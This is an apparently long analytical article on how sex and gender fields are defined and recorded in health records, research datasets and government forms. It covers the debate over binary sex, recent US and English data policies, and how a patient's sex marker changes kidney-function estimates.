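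In the OHDSI forum thread *Should transgenders be excluded from the CDM*, TPMoyer objected to an earlier rule of this kind. A developer replied that changes in recorded gender affected 0.17% of patients in one set of records from Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, and almost nobody in two other databases. Medicaid sometimes reuses identity numbers, so two people can look like one person who changed gender, and the developer assumed that most of the changes were errors. That may well be right, since mistakes can easily outnumber the true members of a very small group, as with the census in England and Wales. But TPMoyer pointed out that nobody can check the assumption in a database that excludes these people. The rule also produces a database in which nobody's gender ever changes, even if it did in life.

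By the time the column reaches a model, its values are usually coded as 0 or 1. The developer sees no missing or odd values and has little reason to suspect that the data were altered earlier.

### Two widely used datasets

Many researchers skip these steps and download a dataset that others have prepared. MIMIC-IV, one of the most popular, contains records of emergency and intensive-care patients from a Boston hospital. MIMIC's *patients table* defines the "gender" column as "the genotypical sex of the patient", which would mean chromosomal sex. Barlas (2025), in *A Critical Look at a Critical Care Dataset*, found that the article introducing the dataset calls the same column "administrative gender". The hospital is very unlikely to have tested every patient's chromosomes, so the second description is much more plausible, but neither explains who chose the value or how. The genotype phrase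 also appears in MIMIC's *The patients table*, the documentation for the previous version, so the curators seem to have carried it over.

Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* counts 191,984 female and 172,643 male patients in MIMIC-IV, which together account for all 364,627 patients. If 0.5% of them are transgender or non-binary, the data includes about 1,800 such people. Barlas could not establish how the hospital had recorded them.

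UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers, documents its column better. According to its notes, field 31, "Sex", came from a central registry when each person joined, and some participants later updated it. The field may therefore mix sex as recorded by the National Health Service with sex as reported by participants. A separate field, 22001, gives genetic sex. Both fields use the same codes, 0 for female and 1 for male, from a list described as "Biological sex", so a researcher who looks up the codes but not the notes could easily miss the difference.

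When a dataset records both chromosomal and self-reported sex, researchers can compare the two. *Discordance in chromosomal and self-reported sex in the UK Biobank* measures how often they disagree. The participant might be transgender or intersex, or somebody might have made a mistake, and a mismatch alone doesn't show which.

### Three assumptions and three errors

Albert and Delano attribute the problem to three assumptions that medicine has long made about sex and gender. The binary assumption is that sex is either male or female and gender is either man or woman. The static assumption is that the sex assigned at birth holds for life. The concordant assumption is that everyone assigned male is a man and everyone assigned female is a woman.

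The MIMIC-IV table reflects all three assumptions. The table is for information that is "consistent for the lifetime of a patient", and its column has two values and is named "gender" but defined in terms of genes. The next section covers the separate dispute over whether sex itself is binary. Even if it is, the other two assumptions would still fail for some patients, because a person's legal marker can change and their gender identity can differ from the sex recorded at birth.

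These assumptions lead to three errors in research. The first, *sex confusion*, is using the column without working out what it means in that dataset. One of Albert and Delano's examples is a model that warns anaesthetists when a patient's blood oxygen may fall during surgery. They praise its developers for showing which measurements lead to each warning. But the model also takes sex from the EHR, and the developers did not fully analyse what that entry records. As far as Albert and Delano know, none of the model's key inputs relies on a hidden adjustment for sex, so this is a risk rather than a known harm.

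*Sex obsession* means treating sex, usually sex assigned at birth, as the fact that matters most. Albert and Delano discuss a model that picks out patients who might benefit from HIV prevention drugs. Male sex in the EHR was one of its six most predictive inputs, and the model could not identify any cases among patients marked female. HIV risk depends on what people do and with whom, which the sex marker captures only roughly, and a transgender woman's record may say M or F. The model's developers reported that they could not measure its performance by gender identity because too few transgender patients had received a diagnosis, a problem that a better sex or gender field alone would not have solved.

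The last error, *sex/gender slippage*, is switching between sex and gender as if they were the same. A Spanish study of COVID-19 apparently took patients' sex from their records and then explained some differences by the childcare that falls mainly on women. Albert and Delano accept that the way people live affects their health, but object that the column doesn't measure it. Sex and gender coincide for most patients, so the explanation could still be right on average. The slippage seems more serious in another of their examples, a 2017 model of suicide attempts that used "gender" as a predictor, although the hospital system began to collect gender identity only that year. Transgender people have a much higher risk of suicide, and researchers who believe they have already accounted for gender may not look for them.

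*Sex Trouble* is a perspective article, so Albert and Delano chose examples to illustrate an argument and did not count how often each error occurs. They do report that none of the machine-learning papers they could find on EHR data discussed how the sex entries came about or what they meant. Barlas's audit three years later found the problem in a dataset whose introductory article had more than 1,500 citations by May 2025. In 2026, Heinke and colleagues searched for standard datasheets for health data and found only 11, which suggests that many other datasets lack a proper description. Together, these findings are good evidence that sex confusion is common, but nobody has yet shown how often it changes a study's conclusion.

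### How often the richer fields are filled in

Using the newer EHR fields for gender identity and sex recorded at birth helps only when those fields are filled in. In 2015 the US government began to require certified record software to include them, but clinics did not have to collect the information, as Lau and colleagues note. Thompson and colleagues checked the records of all 49,314 patients aged 12 or over who made an unplanned visit to the hospital at Rush in 2020. The gender identity field was empty for 76% of them. Rush had long been recognized for its care of LGBTQ patients and had just moved the fields to a more prominent screen, so other hospitals probably did no better at the time.

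Figures from other health systems vary widely. Those for Massachusetts and Ontario come from studies reviewed in *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025). The Mayo Clinic figure comes from *Validation of a Methodology to Investigate Care Inequities for Transgender Patients* (Engstrom, Bellolio and colleagues, 2025).

| Records | Patients | Share with the information |
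|---|---|---|
| Rush, unplanned visits, 2020 | 49,314 | 24% |
| Mass General Brigham, adults | 1.5 million | 20% (gender identity or sex recorded at birth) |
| Ontario primary care, adults | Nearly 400,000 | 0.8% |
| Mayo Clinic, emergency visits for abdominal pain, 2018–2022 | 43,191 | 59% (gender identity and sexual orientation) |

The method of asking probably explains part of the gap. Mayo asked patients the questions at registration and in surveys before their visits. At Rush, the software prompted staff to ask during an emergency admission, but staff could skip the question if they were busy or uncomfortable, or if the patient was unconscious.

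Patients whose gender identity is recorded may not resemble the rest. At Rush, 100 of the 11,943 patients with gender identity data, or 0.84%, counted as transgender or non-binary, somewhat more than the 0.5% to 0.6% estimated for US adults. Perhaps staff were more likely to ask patients they thought might be transgender, or transgender patients had more reason to fill in the field themselves. Either way, the figure can't safely be extrapolated to the whole hospital.

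A completed field can also be wrong. Nine patients at Rush had combinations of legal sex, sex recorded at birth and gender identity that made no sense together, and a manual check found that six of them were not transgender. One was a woman whose husband's first name had been entered as her "preferred name". She also took a medicine that many transgender women use, and staff may have recoded her for these two reasons. Another 41 patients had a gender identity listed as their sexual orientation, apparently because of a fault in transferring old data.

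One of those 41, whom Thompson and colleagues call patient Doe, shows how hard it can be to decide which entry is correct. Doe's structured fields and driving licence all say "male", and his doctors refer to him as "he", but his notes describe male-to-female surgery and continuing oestrogen treatment. Thompson and colleagues counted him as cisgender (not transgender) because that appeared to be how he wanted the clinic to see him, but suggested that health researchers might want to count him differently.

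### Inferring who is transgender

When the fields are empty, researchers studying transgender patients often try to identify them from other parts of the record. They use computational phenotyping, a method developed mainly for illnesses such as asthma. A typical program first selects every patient with a relevant diagnosis code or a word such as "transgender" in the notes. It then looks for supporting evidence, such as an operation or a hormone prescription that doesn't fit the recorded sex, and may use this evidence to sort people into transmasculine and transfeminine groups. Other programs look for conflicting fields, or for combinations such as a male marker with cancer of the vulva.

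Gronsbell and colleagues reviewed 20 of these methods. All but one used fixed rules, and most of the researchers checked their results by reading patients' charts. Eleven measured only the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who belonged to the group. It ranged from 34% to 100%. This figure does not measure how many transgender patients the method missed.

Reading the chart is also a weak check because the reader relies on the same record as the program. If a patient never told a doctor, both will miss them. Only two of the studies compared a method with what patients had reported about themselves. At Fenway Health, a Boston centre that specialises in sexual and gender minorities, the method found 87% of the transgender patients, and 89% of those it flagged were transgender. Among 1.5 million US veterans, another method found 34% of those who had described themselves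 as transgender or gender diverse, and only 48% of those it flagged had done so. Some of the other 52% may be transgender veterans who did not want to say so on a government form, so self-report isn't a perfect standard either. The contrast still suggests that inference works best where patients already feel able to be open and researchers need it least.

Methods that rely on mismatched fields have had especially uneven results. At Partners Healthcare in Boston, chart review showed that every patient flagged only because of a mismatch was cisgender. At the Mayo Clinic, Engstrom and colleagues found that charts supported the flag for 299 of 300 patients identified from their own answers, although they could not confirm this with the patients. Results can differ this much because transgender patients are a small group, so a few typing errors can outnumber the true mismatches, especially if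 many of these patients have matching entries.

Diagnosis codes mostly capture people who sought treatment and received a formal diagnosis. In CancerLinQ, a US database of cancer patients, a method based on codes and recorded sex would have identified 0.003% of patients as transgender, less than a hundredth of the expected share. The codes also change meaning. F64.1 stood for gender identity disorder in adolescents and adults until 2017, when it became "dual role transvestism". Old entries kept the code but now carry the new label, so many transgender adults have a diagnosis in their records that does not describe them.

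This kind of misclassification can affect medical conclusions. A study of insurance claims reported that transgender women on hormone therapy had less prostate cancer than others, but that hormone use was associated with more aggressive disease. Critics replied that the codes used to identify transgender women could also match men being treated for prostate cancer. They noted that only 31.5% of the people identified as transgender women had any record of hormones, compared with 71% in similar datasets.

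Some objections would remain even if the methods were accurate. A program that finds transgender patients lists them without their consent, sometimes after they have chosen not to tell. One team respected that choice by leaving out everyone who had declined to answer the gender questions. Gronsbell and colleagues consider such lists dangerous while governments are restricting gender-related care and seeking access to patients' records. They want researchers to stop reconstructing gender from incomplete records and work on better ways to ask. Thompson and colleagues, by contrast, think studies may need software that reads the notes, because the structured fields miss so many people.

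Patient Doe is a difficult case for both views. A program would probably flag him, and researchers studying the effects of oestrogen would have good reason to include him, but labelling him transgender would override the answer in his record. Gronsbell and colleagues reproduce a recommendation from earlier work that avoids much of this difficulty, which is to name the group by what the data show, for example "people with cervixes as evidenced by procedure codes". Researchers could then describe Doe and similar patients as people taking oestrogen after a particular operation, without claiming anything about who they are, though this doesn't remove the danger of the list.

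### Why the old column persists

The main advantage of the M or F field is that it is almost always filled in. Legal sex was on file for all 1.5 million patients at Mass General Brigham, and the columns in MIMIC-IV and UK Biobank have no missing values. A researcher at Rush who required gender identity would have lost three-quarters of the patients. Albert and Delano suspect that researchers often choose the sex column for this reason, which is reasonable, since dropping most of a sample can introduce worse errors than a mislabelled column does. But some of this completeness comes from the rules for processing the data. OMOP requires an entry for every person, so a missing value becomes a 0, and the insurance conversion deletes people whose entries would be problematic.

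Much software also depends on the column. Hospital systems use it to check orders, and Lau and colleagues report that these systems often reject a pregnancy or prostate test when the patient's marker doesn't match. OHDSI agrees that "gender_concept_id" is a misleading name and wants to change it to "sex_concept_id", but has put this off until the next major release because it would be a "huge lift" for the people who maintain its programs. HL7's *2015May core #490* records a similar proposal to rename the FHIR element "administrativeGender". The committee voted 11 to 0, with one abstention, to keep the name because the descriptions were clear enough. HL7 has since given the list of codes "normative" status, which rules out changes that would break existing systems, and its December 2025 draft of the next version keeps the same definition.

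A hospital that rewrote all its software would still have its old records. To follow patients over 20 years, or to pool data from ten hospitals, researchers need a column that means roughly the same thing throughout. A hospital that starts to record four values will usually have to merge them into two before anyone can compare its new patients with its old ones. It could instead keep M and F but change how it assigns them, for instance by asking for sex recorded at birth instead of copying a licence. This would be more precise for new patients, but unless the hospital also recorded the date of the change, nobody could tell how a patient's M or F had been assigned.

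## The dispute over binary sex and the official rules built on it

Since 2025, official policy in both the United States and England has prioritised recording sex at birth, though the two countries disagree about recording gender identity as well. The American policy is based on the explicit claim that humans have only two biological sexes. Scholars disagree about that claim, partly because they mean different things by "sex".

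### Two kinds of gamete

The case for binary sex starts with gametes, the cells that fuse at fertilisation. Animals make large gametes (eggs) and small ones (sperm), and no animal makes an intermediate type. On this view, a female is an individual of the kind that makes eggs, and a male is one of the kind that makes sperm.

The main attraction of this definition is that it works across species. Female mammals usually have two X chromosomes, but female birds have two different sex chromosomes. In many turtles, sex depends on the temperature of the nest, and a male clownfish can become female. Biologists can still identify the females in all these species because they make eggs. The biologists Goymann, Brumm and Kappeler defend the definition in *Biological Sex Is Binary, Even Though There Is a Rainbow of Sex Roles* (2023) and accuse its critics of imposing human ideas about identity on millions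 of other species. They support efforts to include gender-diverse people but deny that this requires giving up the concept of biological sex.

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted an official version of this view in February 2025. Under HHS's *Sex-Based Definitions*, a female is a person of the sex whose reproductive system has "the biological function of producing eggs". Because the definition refers to function, HHS also counts as female a girl of six, a woman of 70 and women who never produce eggs, since their bodies are of the egg-producing type.

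Some people are harder to classify. A woman with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes and internal testes, but her cells do not respond to testosterone, so she develops typically female external anatomy. She is recorded as female at birth and usually has no reason to doubt this until her periods fail to start. If sex is defined by the function of the gonads, she is male. A person with Swyer syndrome has XY chromosomes and a uterus, but their gonads never developed into ovaries or testes, so it is difficult to say which gamete their body has the function of producing. A few people have both ovarian and testicular tissue.

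HHS answers that such disorders do not amount to a third sex, because they do not produce a third gamete. That is correct, but it only shows that there are at most two categories. Someone who defends the gamete definition can still say that a few people belong clearly to neither sex, or partly to both. That position is hard to refute, but a table column or a form with two compulsory boxes requires every person to fall into exactly one category, or at least a rule for the hard cases.

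### A cluster of traits

In *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), a report on how to ask survey questions, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine instead treat sex as a cluster of bodily traits that includes chromosomes, gonads, hormones, genitals and features that appear at puberty, such as breasts. In most people these traits are either all typical of females or all typical of males. When they aren't, no single trait determines the person's sex. The woman with androgen insensitivity has male-typical chromosomes and gonads but female-typical genitals, and on this view there need not be any further fact about which sex she "really" is.

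Some zoologists apply similar reasoning to other species. McLaughlin and colleagues argue in *Multivariate Models of Animal Sex* (2023) that gamete type, chromosomes, body form and behaviour do not always go together, and that using one word for all of them hides variation worth studying.

An obvious difficulty for the cluster view is deciding which traits belong in the cluster. A beard presumably counts as a male trait because beards are much more common among people whose bodies are of the sperm-producing type, which brings gametes back into the definition. A supporter of the cluster view can accept this, because gametes may explain why the traits tend to occur together without deciding how to classify each individual. The two camps then agree about nearly all the facts but disagree about what a classification is for. An evolutionary biologist comparing humans with birds needs the gamete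 definition, whereas a doctor interpreting a blood test rarely cares about gametes.

The cluster view also differs from the idea that sex is a spectrum, though people often confuse the two. A spectrum would be a single scale from male to female. A man with an extra X chromosome and a man with low testosterone differ from the male pattern in unrelated ways, and the cluster view gives no basis for ranking one as more female than the other.

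### A meaning for each study

Sarah Richardson, a historian and philosopher of science at Harvard, rejects the search for a single definition of sex. In *Sex Contextualism* (2022), she argues that what "sex" should mean in a biomedical study depends on the research question. She was writing about laboratory research, where funders increasingly require scientists to consider sex as a variable. A dish of cells has no gonads and makes no gametes, so calling the cells "male" can only mean that they carry a Y chromosome or came from a male donor. Cells grown in a laboratory sometimes lose the Y, so cells from a male donor may not carry one.

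Researchers can likewise choose which data to use for patient 5, the trans man who takes testosterone, without deciding what his sex is. A study of inherited disease on the X chromosome should use his chromosomes, while a study of red blood cell counts, which testosterone raises, should probably use his hormone levels.

Contextualism makes it harder to combine studies. If one team uses "sex" to mean chromosomes and another uses it to mean hormones, pooling their results under one heading would be a mistake. Those who define sex by gametes could also object that chromosomes and hormones are merely related to sex and should be called by their own names. But the practice would be much the same, since researchers would still have to record the particular trait their study needs. A larger problem is that a researcher who has inherited a single column of Ms and Fs can't choose which variable to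 use, as contextualism requires.

### How many people are intersex

Estimates of how many people are intersex range from about 0.02% to 1.7% or more. Nearly all of the difference comes from which conditions are counted.

The high figure comes from *How Sexually Dimorphic Are We?* (2000), in which Blackless and colleagues, including the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling, surveyed medical literature published since 1955. They looked for every departure from an ideal male or female body in chromosomes, gonads, hormones or genitals, and concluded that these might affect as many as 2% of births. The psychologist and physician Leonard Sax replied in *How Common Is Intersex?* (2002) that most clinicians do not regard many of these conditions as intersex. He would limit the word to people whose chromosomes do not match their anatomy, or whose anatomy cannot be classed as male or female. Sax reached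 his figure by removing conditions from the earlier total, without using new data.

| Condition | Share of births in Blackless and colleagues' estimate | Counted by Sax |
|---|---|---|
| Late-onset congenital adrenal hyperplasia | 1.5% | No |
| Klinefelter syndrome (usually XXY), Turner syndrome (one X) and other chromosome variations | 0.193% | No |
| Absence of a vagina | 0.017% | No |
| Androgen insensitivity, complete or partial | 0.008% | Yes |
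| Classic congenital adrenal hyperplasia | 0.008% | Yes |
| Both ovarian and testicular tissue, or ambiguous anatomy of unknown cause | 0.002% | Yes |
| Total | 1.73% | 0.018% |

Late-onset congenital adrenal hyperplasia accounts for 87% of the higher total. In congenital adrenal hyperplasia, the adrenal glands produce too much of the hormones that masculinise the body. The classic form can give a newborn girl ambiguous genitals. The late-onset form usually doesn't affect anatomy at birth and may later cause acne, extra body hair or irregular periods, or nothing noticeable. Estimates of how often a newborn's sex is unclear should therefore exclude the late-onset form, though researchers studying how far hormone levels vary within each sex have good reason to include it.

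In a letter published in 2003, the political scientist Carrie Hull listed errors in the survey behind the higher figure and put the corrected total at about 0.37%. But including mild differences in the position of the urethra, which affect a few boys in every thousand, would raise any of these totals.

In a hospital with 50,000 patients, Sax's definition would cover about 9 people and the broad one about 860. Some 750 of the 860 would have late-onset adrenal hyperplasia, and most of them could choose between "male" and "female" without hesitation, so the larger number is poor evidence that the form needs a third box. The hospital still has reason to pay attention to the smaller group, because a doctor treating one of the nine needs to know about the condition. Neither figure is an estimate of how many people are non-binary. Many intersex people are men or women, and patient 6 objected to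 the form over gender identity, which a count of these conditions doesn't measure.

### What biology cannot settle about a form

Even if the gamete definition is right and every human being is either male or female, a hospital's column may still record sex incorrectly. The registration clerk doesn't examine gametes, but copies a licence or asks a question. As the previous section showed, the meaning of the answer can then change several times before it reaches a researcher. Under HHS's definition, Patient 5's "M" and the "F" of a woman with androgen insensitivity would both be wrong.

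Suppose instead that sex is not binary and that 1.7% of people fit neither category well. A two-value column could still be useful. If a disease affects 10% of men and 2% of women, and 1.7% of the entries in each group belong in the other, the recorded rates would be about 9.9% and 2.1%. A researcher who discarded the column because it was imperfect would lose sight of a difference that it records almost in full. But the column would be useless for studying the 1.7%.

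So whether to keep a binary sex column, and whether to add anything beside it, depends on who fills it in, what researchers will use it for, and which patients it describes badly. People can agree on these points without agreeing about the biology. The policies of the two governments show that people can also want different forms despite sharing a view of the biology.

### The American order

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, *Defending Women From Gender Ideology Extremism and Restoring Biological Truth* (2025). The order makes it US policy "to recognize two sexes, male and female", and describes them as unchangeable. It defines a female as a person who belongs, "at conception", to the sex that produces the large reproductive cell. Federal forms that ask for a person's sex must offer male or female and may not ask for gender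 identity. Passports and other federal identity documents must show sex as the order defines it, although the passport form had offered an "X" since 2022.

The reference to conception makes the definition harder to apply. A newly fertilised egg has no reproductive system, so only genetics could distinguish the sexes at that point, and under HHS's guidance sex is "determined genetically at conception". Hardly anyone has a record of their chromosomes, so agencies will go on collecting people's answers and copies of their documents.

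The order also states that sex does not include gender identity. That alone would be a reason to use two columns, since tables normally record separate attributes separately. But the order rules out a column for gender identity on the ground that it is subjective and "does not provide a meaningful basis for identification". This may be a fair objection to using gender identity to identify a prisoner or a traveller, but it is a much weaker objection to recording it in a health survey, since health surveys routinely ask about subjective things such as pain and mood.

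Supporters argue mainly from women's rights and medicine. In its announcement of the definitions, HHS (2025) quoted Dorothy Fink, the official responsible for women's health, who pointed out that sex can influence how a disease presents and how doctors should diagnose and treat it. Few opponents would deny this. It is a good argument for recording sex carefully, but it gives no reason to stop asking about gender identity.

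### How federal questions changed

Bouton and Redfield (2026) traced the order's effects over the following year in *Removal of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity from Federal Data Collections*, a study for the Williams Institute at the University of California, Los Angeles. They compared questionnaires from before and after the order, mostly using documents agencies must file when they change a form. Of the roughly 360 federal data collections that lost a measure of sexual orientation or gender identity, 338 lost gender identity. The collections ranged from national surveys to application forms. In 16 cases the evidence was indirect, such as a published report that no longer mentioned transgender people, but Bouton and Redfield still consider the total conservative.

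The effect of the removals depended on how an agency had asked about sex and gender. In 194 collections, a single question had mixed sex with gender identity. The National Health Interview Survey, for instance, asked whether people described themselves as male, female, transgender, nonbinary or another gender. Such a question does not record the sex at birth of someone who answers "transgender", so an official who cared about biological sex had some reason to dislike it. The other 144 collections had asked two questions, usually sex at birth and then current gender. Agencies typically deleted the gender question from these and kept the one on sex, so they learned nothing more about anyone's sex than before.

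An order intended to establish biological sex in federal data has made the measure of it vaguer in at least one large survey. The National Survey on Drug Use and Health used to ask what sex people were assigned at birth on their original birth certificate. It now asks, "Are you male or female?" Patient 5 could answer the old question only one way, but he might well answer "male" to the new one.

About 15 collections stopped offering "intersex" as an answer. Although the order does not mention sexual orientation, 62 collections dropped a measure of it. The National Youth Tobacco Survey kept its question but reduced seven answers, including "gay or lesbian" and "asexual", to "straight or heterosexual" and "not heterosexual", so analysts cannot later separate the groups that were combined.

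With the approval of the White House budget office, agencies changed 300 collections through the "non-substantive" route and put only 34 through public notice and comment. The budget office also let agencies replace "gender" with "sex" without seeking approval in any question that already had just two answers. Bouton and Redfield found many such replacements but did not count them, because the answers stayed the same. But when someone later combines several years of data, the column's heading changes from "gender" to "sex" partway through while its codes stay the same.

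Officials kept some questions because Congress had required them. The National Crime Victimization Survey includes a question about attacks motivated by prejudice against a person's gender identity. Officials planned to drop it but kept it after a legal review, because a 2009 hate crimes law names gender identity and the government has a duty to report on such crimes.

### Research archives and the courts

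The order also reached data that researchers had already collected. In March 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) emailed scientists who run federally funded archives of human data to remind them of the order. According to The Transmitter's *U.S. human data repositories 'under review' for gender identity descriptors*, at least 34 archives then posted a notice that they were under review for possible changes. They included a major archive of mental health data and another on Alzheimer's disease. In its email, the NIH did not explain what the archives would have to change.

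Joshua Gordon, a former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, told The Transmitter that removing gender identity would be "incredibly disturbing". Without data on it, researchers cannot study why transgender people have higher rates of suicide and several mental illnesses. Gordon said it "doesn't matter" whether the categories are biologically real or come from society, because either way they identify people at high risk, so his argument would hold even if the order were right about sex.

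Lenacapavir is a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV infection. As Dawson (2025) describes in *The Trump Administration Executive Order on Gender Continues to Reverberate*, one of the drug's main trials deliberately included transgender and non-binary people, and according to the approved label, gender identity made no clinically significant difference to how the body handles the drug. The label could not have included this finding if the trial had recorded only sex. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) nonetheless leaves transgender people out of its recommendations on lenacapavir.

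One federal court set aside the HHS definitions and a related memo to agencies, and ordered the government to restore certain websites and datasets. The ruling did not require HHS to undo everything it had done under the guidance, and it left officials free to try again with a lawful policy. Dawson notes that the CDC still cited the HHS guidance among its priorities in September 2025. When the agency restored a page on transgender people and HIV, it added a banner rejecting the page's contents.

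### Record software in late 2026

The order binds federal agencies. Private hospitals may still decide what to ask patients, but the order affects them through their software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for EHR systems. Updated standards due to apply from January 2026 would have required certified systems to handle gender identity, pronouns and several related fields.

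In March 2025 the office announced that it would not enforce this. Under ASTP/ONC's *Enforcement Discretion Notices* (2025), a system can receive certification even if it records only "female" and "male" and has no place for gender identity. The notice also exempts developers from including the "sex parameter for clinical use" field. A clinician uses that field to specify which sex-based settings suit a patient for a particular test or treatment, not to record identity, so it seems well suited to a policy concerned with biological differences in medicine.

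KFF Health News' *Doctors Will No Longer Be Required To Record Patients' Sexual Orientation* says that health care providers can still collect the information. The headline is slightly misleading because the rule applied to software, not to what doctors wrote in it. By then, the government had removed gender identity from Medicare enrolment forms and from veterans' personal information pages.

The exemption was to last 12 months, or until HHS changed the underlying rules. According to AHIMA (2025), an association for people who manage health records, HHS then proposed removing 34 of the programme's 60 requirements. The proposal would also have adopted a new national list of data elements, with sex, sexual orientation and gender identity removed or revised to comply with the order.

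The final rule came out in late October 2026 and was more modest. It cuts 14 requirements and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The headings of the rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), do not include patient demographics, the requirement that covers these fields, so that requirement has probably survived. The rule does have a part on data standards, where the proposed change to the list of data elements would belong. Meanwhile, the 12 months ran out in March 2026 unless the office extended them. Although the formal position is somewhat unclear, under official ASTP/ONC guidance developers need only show that their systems can record female and male. Companies therefore have little regulatory reason to build a gender identity field if they have no commercial reason to do so.

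### England's review and its new standard

England's policy grew out of a complaint about poor data on sex. The previous British government asked Alice Sullivan, a sociologist at University College London, to examine how public bodies collect such data, and she published her main report on 19 March 2025. The Sullivan Review recommended that public bodies record biological sex by default and ask about gender identity in a separate question where they need it. It objected to questions that combine sex and gender identity, and to the National Health Service (NHS) practice of giving people who change gender a new patient number and a changed marker. According to BBC coverage summarised in Sex Matters' *Healthcare*, the review found that poor recording had led to missed cancer screening and overlooked criminal convictions.

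The government acted on one point the next day, when the Health Secretary told the NHS to stop changing the patient numbers of under-18s. It has moved more slowly on the rest. *Data, Statistics and Research on Sex and Gender Independent Review* (Merron, 2026), a health minister's answer to a parliamentary question, lists work still in progress, including common definitions of sex and gender identity for all government statistics. Merron said the principle behind this work is that sex and gender identity are not always the same, and that "it is important for patients that we record both accurately".

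The clearest result so far is a revision of the Core Information Standard, which specifies what health and care organisations should include when they share a person's record. *Release Notes Core Information Standard V2.01* (2026), from PRSB, the body that sets standards for British care records, removes the items "Gender" and "Sex" and adds five new ones. The version on the NHS's *Core Information Standard* (2026) site has the same list. Here is how patient 5 would appear under the revised standard and on a US federal form.

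| Item | English record under the 2026 standard | US federal form under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Sex at birth (observed): female | Female by the order's definition, though he may answer "male" |
| Administrative gender | Male, if the national patient database lists him that way | Not a separate item |
| Gender identity | Man | Not asked |
| Additional information about gender identity | Anything relevant that he wants known | Not asked |
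| Pronouns | He/him | Not asked |

Sex at birth is the only one of the five that PRSB makes mandatory. Administrative gender is a "read only legacy" item, so local staff can see the entry in the national database but cannot change it through this record. Keeping the item is awkward but sensible, for the same reasons that the old M or F column persists elsewhere.

The release notes for the new standard warn that if a screen shows sex at birth, administrative gender and gender identity together, anyone who glances at it may learn that the patient is transgender. PRSB has added this to its log of safety hazards, along with another called "Mis-interpretation of sex". The old standard had a similar warning about the sex item alone. For patient 5, separate fields carry the same risk of disclosure as the dated entries discussed earlier, so again a hospital has to decide who can see each field.

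Sex Matters, the campaign group that objected to a single field, points out that NHS design guidance from 2009 already distinguished "sex" from "current gender" and warned that "gender" alone was too ambiguous to be safe. Staff then mostly left the sex field blank and entered patients' sex under gender, which patients could later change. If that account is right, England is now retrying a good idea that failed before because staff rarely filled in the sex field. Making the sex-at-birth field mandatory is an obvious remedy.

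Transgender groups object to the priority given to that field. The campaign group TransActual argues in *NHS England is quietly changing how it records patient data* that a "historical sex marker alone" does not tell a doctor whether a patient needs cervical or prostate screening. It fears that trans people who already avoid doctors will stay away more often, leaving further gaps in the data. It also complains that NHS England did not consult the patients affected and followed a review the group considers biased. The statement does not name the Core Information Standard. PRSB's notes record that the old items were removed "following consultation", but do not specify who took part.

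The objection about screening is valid, but it applies to any single marker, including the one that patients could change. The new standard at least keeps gender identity alongside sex at birth. TransActual's point about trust is harder to answer, because no definition will improve the data on people who no longer come to the clinic.

### One distinction lost, another gained

Both governments treat sex at birth as the most important fact to record, and both have moved away from questions that blend it with gender identity. But the United States has removed the distinction between the two from most of the federal collections that had it, while England has added it to a standard that previously had only "Sex" and "Gender". Researchers will eventually be able to compare trans men with other men in English records, if the fields are filled in, but not in the revised American surveys, however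 large the sample.

The policies differ in whether the government thinks gender identity is worth knowing about. The biological dispute does little to explain this difference. A minister who firmly believed that sex is binary could defend the English standard without contradiction, since it records sex and gender identity separately. Sullivan recommends much the same approach.

Neither policy corrects existing records. English hospitals hold millions of entries under the old headings, and a mandatory field puts them under pressure to fill it with whatever data they have. If a hospital copies each patient's old marker into "Sex at birth (observed)", patient 5 will be recorded as male at birth, as he was in the OMOP database. To avoid this, hospitals would have to ask patients again, or leave the mandatory field empty until they can.

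## How the binary field affects patients and models

Many medical programs use the M or F in a patient's record as an input. In the standard estimate of kidney function, that letter alone can determine whether a patient qualifies for a drug.

### One blood test, two results

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the speed at which the kidneys filter blood. Measuring it directly requires giving the patient a tracer and timing how fast the kidneys clear it, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Creatinine builds up when the kidneys filter less, but muscular people also have more of it even when their kidneys are healthy. The estimate must therefore account for muscle, and sex serves as a rough substitute for it. Among the 4,337 adults in *Sex- and age-specific associations between body composition markers and estimated glomerular filtration* (2026), median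 creatinine was 85 µmol/L in men and 69 µmol/L in women. Fat-free mass made up 76% of men's weight and 66% of women's.

NIDDK's *eGFR Equations for Adults*, from the US government's institute for kidney disease, gives the equation that has applied since 2021. For a creatinine level C above 0.9 mg/dL, the estimate (eGFR) is

male: 142 × (C/0.9)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age

female: 142 × (C/0.7)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age × 1.012.

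For a 40-year-old with a creatinine of 1.2, the age term is 0.780 for either sex, but the creatinine term is 0.708 with the male value and 0.524 with the female one. The result, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size, is 142 × 0.708 × 0.780 = 78.4 if the patient is marked M and 142 × 0.524 × 0.780 × 1.012 = 58.7 if the same patient is marked F.

Dividing the second formula by the first cancels the age terms and the creatinine level, leaving 1.012 × (0.7/0.9)^1.2, or about 0.75. At any age, and at any creatinine level above 0.9, an F therefore lowers the estimate by about a quarter, so everybody whose result as a man would be between 60 and 80 falls below 60 as a woman. A result of 60 is the boundary between two of the bands doctors use to grade kidney function, and it is also the minimum for prescribing some drugs.

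The adjustment is also only an average. *Study variation in estimating Glomerular Filtration Rate (GFR)* (2026) gives separate coefficients for individual studies. The female multiplier is 1.012 in the official equation, but 0.917 in one study and 1.081 in another, and the margins of error for the two studies do not overlap.

### Which letter suits a patient on hormones

*Transgender Person and Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* (Sheikh, Javed and Dunn, 2021) describes a 58-year-old trans man who asked a clinic for Truvada, a drug that prevents HIV infection. His creatinine had risen from 0.9 to 1.2 during 15 months on testosterone. The clinic calculated his kidney function as a woman's, got 52, and turned him down because Truvada requires more than 60. Calculated as a man's, it would have been 69. His doctors did not consider him a candidate for Descovy either. That similar drug is available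 to patients with estimates as low as 30, but its main trial had covered only people who mostly had receptive anal sex.

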